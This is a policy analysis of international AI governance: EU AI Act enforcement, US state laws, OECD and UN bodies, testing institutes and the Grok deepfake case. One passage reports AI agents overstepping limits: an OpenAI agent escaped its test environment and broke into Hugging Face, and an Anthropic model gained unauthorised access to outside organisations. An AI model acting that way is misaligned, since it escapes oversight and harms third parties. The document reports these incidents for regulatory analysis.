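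*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets the rules for the European Commission's evaluations. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can bring in outside experts after checking for ties to the developer, including any contracts in the previous 12 months. It can also make the developer switch off software that records what the testers do. This helps keep the test questions secret, which is a weak point of voluntary testing.

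Suppose a US company sells a model in the EU and the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, warns that it could help novices carry out serious cyberattacks. The company refuses to let anyone from Brussels examine it. The case might develop like this:

1. The AI Office talks to the company informally. The European Commission calls such dialogues its "first tool of choice".
2. The AI Office demands the company's test results and other documents. It finds that they don't settle the question.
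3. The Commission adopts a decision that requires access to the model. The decision specifies what the company must provide and by when.
4. The deadline passes, and the Commission opens proceedings. It sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply.
5. The Commission imposes a fine for the refusal. It does not have to prove that the model is dangerous.
6. The company appeals to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

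The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

A rich company might pay even a large fine rather than give the AI Office access to its model. The Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as the company refuses, but only in a sentence on how to calculate them, and it sets no rate. The stronger threat is losing the European market. The Commission can ask the company to withdraw the model, and fine it again if it doesn't. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and the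 company appears to have broken the Act.

The company could still leave the EU and sell the model elsewhere. It might also have government support. In September 2026 the White House persuaded American developers to withhold models from British testers, and it could ask them to refuse the EU too. They would then have to weigh the US government's goodwill against a fine and the loss of a very large market.

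### The first uses of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggested. He found that the requests showed the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions.

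The first difficult case concerns two accidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

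It is unclear whether the Act covers these accidents, and the EU's courts may have to decide. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts such testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the office has little power over a model during the months when its developer knows least about it. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes an agent breaking into another company's computers, even if nobody meant to test it there. The exemption would also be harder to claim if the agent ran on a model that customers could already buy.

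Without waiting for an answer, OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A company unsure of its duties has good reason to file more than it must when the regulator can fine it for under-reporting.

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly known fines or forced withdrawals under the rules for general-purpose models. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to go further by using evaluations, market removals and fines. They also complain that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and want the EU to be able to check facts such as the computing power a company used. The complaint is fair, because a developer that understated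 its computing power could avoid the systemic-risk rules until someone found out. But four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate companies of this size, and a fine based on a weak case could lead to an early defeat in court.

### Three US states

California, New York and Illinois have written into law commitments similar to those companies made at Seoul. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million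 for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits would partly answer the objection that nobody outside these companies checks whether they follow their own frameworks. The Federal Trade Commission has wider powers to investigate, but it has no list of duties written for AI developers.

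### Does EU law set practice worldwide?

Many people in Brussels hope that the EU's AI rules will spread beyond Europe. Companies often apply EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and other governments sometimes copy EU laws. Researchers call this the Brussels effect, and the EU's data protection law of 2018 is a standard example.

There is some evidence that EU law influences frontier developers' practices outside Europe. In their reports under the G7 code, developers cite EU legislation as an influence, and five of them published or expanded safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A framework usually covers a whole company, so a change made in response to EU law also applies to a model sold in Brazil, for example. But some of those deadlines were American, and most of the companies have their headquarters in California, so it is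 hard to tell how much of the effect came from Europe.

There is less evidence that the EU has changed products outside its borders. Companies can also respond to a strict law by delaying a product or keeping it out of the market, as developers have done with some models in the EU, while releasing it unchanged elsewhere. A large company can even decline the EU's preferred way of complying, as Meta did when it refused to sign the code, though it still has to obey the Act.

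Other governments have been slow to copy the Act too. The Act and the Council of Europe's convention both take their definition of AI from the OECD. The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which gives governments elsewhere a reason to wait. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has failed to persuade Donald Trump to support a global agreement on AI and is trying again now that his party has lost both chambers of Congress. The EU would need such an agreement less if companies already followed its rules everywhere.

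The labelling rules should provide a clearer test, because anyone outside the EU can now generate an image with a popular tool and check whether it is marked. A developer can't easily know where an image will end up, so it is simplest to mark everything its model produces. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on how to do this.

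## Where do the bodies overlap, and what do they leave uncovered?

The international bodies overlap most in describing AI's risks, but very few can act on them. When people used Grok to make sexual images of strangers around New Year 2026, British and EU regulators responded, along with three Southeast Asian governments. The OECD, the UN and the testing institutes had no visible part in stopping it.

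| Body | Who belongs | What it produces | Whom it addresses | What it can demand | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, under its AI Principles | Probably 48 adherents | Principles, policy database, incident monitor | Governments and AI actors | Nothing from companies; surveys of governments | No penalty |
| G7 code, monitored by the OECD | Organisations from eligible countries | Company reports | Developers of advanced AI | Nothing | The company's name stays off a list |
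| UK institute | UK government | Model tests, research | Developers | Nothing by law | It can warn ministers or publish |
| US centre | US government | Model tests, guidance | Developers and US agencies | Nothing by law | It can test only models with public weights |
| The network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests, guidance on methods | Testers | Nothing | The others go ahead alone |
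| AI summits | 91 signatories at New Delhi | Declarations, company pledges | Governments and companies | Nothing | No penalty |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Annual report, briefs | Governments | Nothing | It relies on published research |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Chairs' summary | Governments | Nothing | No penalty |
| UNESCO | Its member states | Ethics recommendation, readiness assessments | Governments | Nothing from companies | No penalty |
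| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | No published results yet | Governments | No known powers | Unknown |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | A treaty | Governments | Progress reports, once in force | Discussion among members |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | 27 EU countries | Rules and investigations | Companies that sell in the EU | Documents, model access, withdrawal | Fines, loss of the market |
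| Ofcom | UK regulator | Codes and investigations | Online services | Information, changes to a service | Fines; a court can order blocking |

### Two scientific reports and many principles

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. In 2026 the two groups published within five months of each other, and both covered sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and the limits of testing. Both review existing research, so their experts read many of the same studies. Each group could be a useful check on the other, but they are less independent than they appear because Bengio helps lead both.

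The subjects differ enough to justify two reports. Bengio's team concentrates on general-purpose models, while the UN panel also looked at mistranslated prescriptions and at safeguards that don't fit local habits. Comparing them is most useful where they leave different impressions. A minister who read only the panel's remark about deepfakes "heavily influencing" elections would be more alarmed than one who read Bengio and colleagues on how little misleading content comes from AI. The two teams could save effort by sharing their literature searches, and help readers by explaining where they disagree.

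The sets of principles are harder to defend, and another voluntary or broadly worded set would not help much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists six international efforts between 2019 and 2024, including those of the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the Council of Europe. It reports that many researchers consider such efforts insufficient because so many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

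Having several texts also lets governments choose the least demanding one. A government that wants to carry out mass surveillance can cite the OECD's principles, which call for respect for human rights but ban no particular use, and ignore UNESCO's recommendation, which rejects mass surveillance outright. The United States declined to sign the Paris summit statement but signed the New Delhi one, which committed it to less. The duplication also strains small countries, whose few diplomats have to follow the Global Dialogue, the Geneva summit and the UN's review of its digital compact between May and September 2027.

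### Company reports and model tests

A large developer may now describe its risk management in an OECD report, a safety framework promised at Seoul, documents for the EU's AI Office and a framework required by California. Much of the content is the same, but New York, the EU and California set different deadlines for reporting incidents. If a security breach fell under all three sets of rules, the developer would have to send a first report to New York within 72 hours (from January 2027), to the EU within five days if it had signed the code of practice, and to California within 15 days.

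Some of the overlapping reporting is wasted work, and a common form would reduce it. The OECD has designed one, but no government has to use it. The bigger problem is that a company can do the easy reporting and avoid the rest, because an unverified OECD report looks much like a serious disclosure. Meta filed no OECD report and declined to sign the EU code, though it could not opt out of the AI Act.

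The most useful overlap is when several institutes test the same model. The British and American institutes got different results when they measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hacking skills, and the network's members found that their own instructions and software had changed a model's scores. A single tester would have missed both problems. But every extra tester needs time with the model before release, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to favour whichever institute asks for the least. Governments can also interfere, as the White House did with British testing in September 2026. Two or three institutes that test independently and then compare their logs would provide most of the benefit, whereas ten separate requests for access would mainly give developers a reason to refuse.

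### Attempts to join up the work

The most substantial merger was between the OECD's AI work and the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and 13 other founding members launched in June 2020 to turn principles into practical projects. The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat from the start, and the two bodies shared many members and worked on similar subjects. In July 2024 they agreed to combine their AI work under the partnership's name, with OECD countries and the partnership's other members participating on equal terms.

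The merger removed one duplicate set of meetings and brought India into the OECD's work on AI without requiring it to adhere to the Principles. It also widened the group of countries whose companies can file reports under the G7 code. But it left the OECD, the partnership and the adherents to the Principles with three overlapping membership lists. It also did not discourage new bodies, and two years later the UN had added a panel and a dialogue, and China had founded its cooperation organisation.

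A looser attempt at coordination began in September 2021, when eight intergovernmental organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the European Commission and the World Bank, launched a coalition called globalpolicy.AI. Its main visible product is a website that directs readers to the members' work. This helps officials find guidance, but the coalition can't assign a subject to one member or tell another to stop working on it. The organisations have coordinated better by borrowing each other's wording. The OECD's definition of an AI system appears to have done more to align European laws than the coalition has.

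### What happened with Grok

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then made an enormous number of requests for Grok to undress other people. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from it. By the lower estimate, 1.8 million of the later images were sexual, far more than the 43,000 videos that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held at its peak in 2023.

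The figure of 23,000 images of children is an estimate, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate scaled up from the 101 it found in a sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone could put the estimate off by about a fifth in either direction, but even the low end of that range is many thousands.

X restricted image generation on its platform to paying users on 8 January. A week later it said it would stop Grok's account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards. They also found that Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual content in private.

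Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so within a day, making them the first countries to ban it (Berry, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, 2026). The Philippines was the third to block it, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access by about 25 January, after X agreed to safety measures (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*, 2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", according to the ministry's statement in the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

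The blocks produced promises within three weeks, but there is reason to doubt that the promises were effective. Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another in mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January, according to The Independent. Grok made sexualised versions in response to 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests. By the second round, Malaysia and the Philippines had already lifted their blocks. X had said that some of its limits would depend on local law, so Grok may have been more restricted in Malaysia than in Britain. Neither the Malaysian nor the Philippine government appears to have published tests that would show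 whether the limits worked there.

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January and had reached no finding when it updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. It had discovered that accounts without age checks could sometimes see pornography on X, and X corrected this at once. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. If it finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X reply before it decides. People in the pictures had waited nine months by October, though Ofcom has good reason to be thorough because it may have to defend a large fine in court.

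Britain changed its criminal law more quickly. Ofcom noted that sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already an offence, and that creating one or asking someone to create one became an offence on 6 February. This allows the police to pursue the user who requested the image, but does not by itself force the company to build a better filter. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

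The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform, as the law requires for changes with a critical impact on risk (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If she is right that Grok is part of X's service or a related system, X's reports omitted the product that caused the harm, and no regulator made X correct them before the harm occurred.

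The Grok case was still undecided in early December. The Commission's earlier investigation of X took two years and ended in a €120 million fine, partly for misleading blue checkmarks. X is contesting that fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. If the Grok case takes as long, a decision would come in early 2028.

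Meanwhile, EU lawmakers had added a ban on AI systems that make such images. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who co-led the work, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law". Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed a new rule or only had to enforce existing ones. The ban does add something, because the heaviest duties of the Digital Services Act fall on very large platforms, not on small undressing sites.

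The EU's ban on AI nudification tools had little effect on its first day. Researchers found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites still accessible in the EU, NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. But preparations for enforcement were late. Months earlier, a national regulator had told Tech Policy Press, for *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, that nobody had fully settled how national authorities and the AI Office would share the work.

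### What the OECD, the UN and the institutes could have done

The OECD's monitor recorded the case in *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry that software wrote from news reports and that the OECD says does not represent its official views. xAI has never filed a company report under the G7 code, so the OECD had none to compare with events. A victim could have complained to a National Contact Point and asked for mediation, but X could have declined.

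The UN had even fewer means to respond. The General Assembly did not appoint its scientific panel until 12 February, and the Global Dialogue first met in July. Even a fully working panel could only have described the problem, as it did that summer when it estimated how many children had been depicted in sexual deepfakes.

The testing institutes could have helped. Grok was already on sale, so testers didn't need xAI's permission to use it. The nine reporters learned a great deal from 98 prompts and pictures of themselves. A national institute could have run a larger version of that test in an afternoon, repeated it after each of X's announcements, and told Malaysia whether the new limits worked there. Testing for images of children is harder, because possessing them is a crime in Britain even if a machine made them. An institute would need legal authority for those tests, but it wouldn't face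 that obstacle when testing with pictures of consenting adults.

X could have ignored the results, because the institutes have no power over it. But Ofcom and the Commission could have used the results as evidence, and the three governments that blocked Grok would have had something more reliable than a promise.

### Why the institutes look elsewhere

Most published tests by the British and American institutes concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or loss of control. Most recorded incidents involve more ordinary misuse, and deepfake videos alone have outnumbered several older kinds of AI incident combined. The network has also tested agents on fraud, and the British institute has a team that studies the use of AI for child sexual abuse. But neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published a test of whether a named model will make a fake nude image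 of a real person or clone a voice without consent.

There are good reasons for testing institutes to focus on engineered pathogens rather than deepfakes. Judging whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists and security clearance, while checking whether an image model can produce a nude doesn't require a laboratory. A government can also correct its response to deepfakes as cases come in, but it may not have that chance in an engineered pandemic. And regulators already deal with deepfakes, but not with pathogens designed with AI. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission could fine Meta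 up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which no testing institute could do.

Platform regulators usually act only after harm has occurred, and they examine the service that spreads an image more readily than the model that made it. The Meta case began in April 2024 and has still produced only a preliminary finding. Ofcom could not investigate illegal images made in the standalone version of Grok. Under this division of labour, none of the bodies was responsible for checking an image or voice model's safeguards before release.

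The institutes could fill this gap without giving up their work on weapons. They could add a short standard test of whether a model makes sexual images of real people or copies a voice without proof of consent, and publish the results by product name. The usual reason for secrecy is weak here, since a pass rate contains no instructions an abuser could use.

### The view from outside the OECD and the network

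Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines belong to neither the network nor the group of OECD adherents, yet all three blocked Grok, and Indonesia and Malaysia did so before Ofcom or the European Commission had opened a formal case. The Lowy Institute interprets this as a shift by Southeast Asian states from late adopters of AI rules to early movers. The three countries controlled access to their own markets but lacked a way to check the company's assurances.

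However, blocking a chatbot also cuts off people who use it for homework or work, and a government that dislikes criticism could find other reasons to block it. A country with few paying users has little bargaining power anyway.

African governments face a different set of problems, which they can learn little about by testing whether a model can break into a simulated network. Segun and colleagues describe altered audio and automated accounts that spread false stories in Kenya's 2022 election, and an attempt to use ChatGPT to influence voters in Ghana, where OpenAI closed the accounts involved. They also worry about the use of facial recognition against political opponents and about dependence on foreign suppliers such as Huawei, a Chinese company that plans to spend $430 million on data centres in Africa.

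Their proposals include an African safety institute, test sets in more than 25 African languages, an early warning system and a yearly forum under the African Union. The language tests look like the best place to start because they cost far less than an institute and would be useful to developers everywhere. Kenya's contribution to the network's joint exercises has also shown that a small team can produce them. An institute would take longer, and companies would refuse its requests as they have refused the British institute's, since they have even less reason to care about the African market.

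### A central agency, better links or national law first?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues in detail for a central agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments would first require their own developers to give notice of very large training runs, protect their models and submit to independent tests. The agency would then check that each country's rules met a common standard, and would eventually inspect data centres. Countries that failed these checks could not import the most advanced chips, which would make joining worthwhile.

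Belfield argues that chips make the plan practical. Leading models need huge numbers of them, and many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has at least six manufacturers. He accepts that the plan would be much less appealing if developers found ways to build powerful models with much less computing. It also depends on goodwill that has since declined. He expected the agency to grow out of the summits and the network of institutes, but the summits have shifted towards investment, and the United States did not take part in the network's last two published joint tests.

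Scholefield and colleagues would give the network more authority. Under their proposed treaty, any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits, and the institutes could together order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Agreeing on the amount would be difficult, since the proposals they reviewed set the lowest threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. It is also unclear what evidence would justify a pause, because a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice build a weapon.

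Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *International Affairs* in 2024 for strengthening the existing bodies and the links between them. They thought rivalry between states and disagreement over priorities made a powerful new institution unrealistic. Events since have mostly supported their pessimism about new institutions, though globalpolicy.AI suggests that links between weak bodies can also be weak.

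One argument for putting national law first is that governments already have courts and inspectors and can close their markets to products. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and gave his top rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI. He credits the agency's powers to review evidence before a product goes on sale and to recall it afterwards, which the international bodies lack. His ratings are one person's judgment, and the agency had not yet authorised a generative AI device, so its success with narrower software may not carry over to generative AI.

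Grok's image tools would probably have fallen outside the treaty-based proposals, because a model can make a fake nude from a photograph with far less computation than a frontier language model needs. The tools lacked a safeguard, and the authorities that got X to make changes used national law or closed their national markets. National law works less well for an unreleased model that could help with a major cyberattack, since the country at risk may have no authority over the developer.

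Advocates of these positions sometimes overstate their differences, as Belfield's own plan begins with domestic regulation. Regulators could take an easier step than any of these by sharing test results while a case is open. Ofcom, the European Commission and the Malaysian authorities all needed to know whether Grok's new limits worked, and one well-designed test, run from all three places on the same day, could have shown this.
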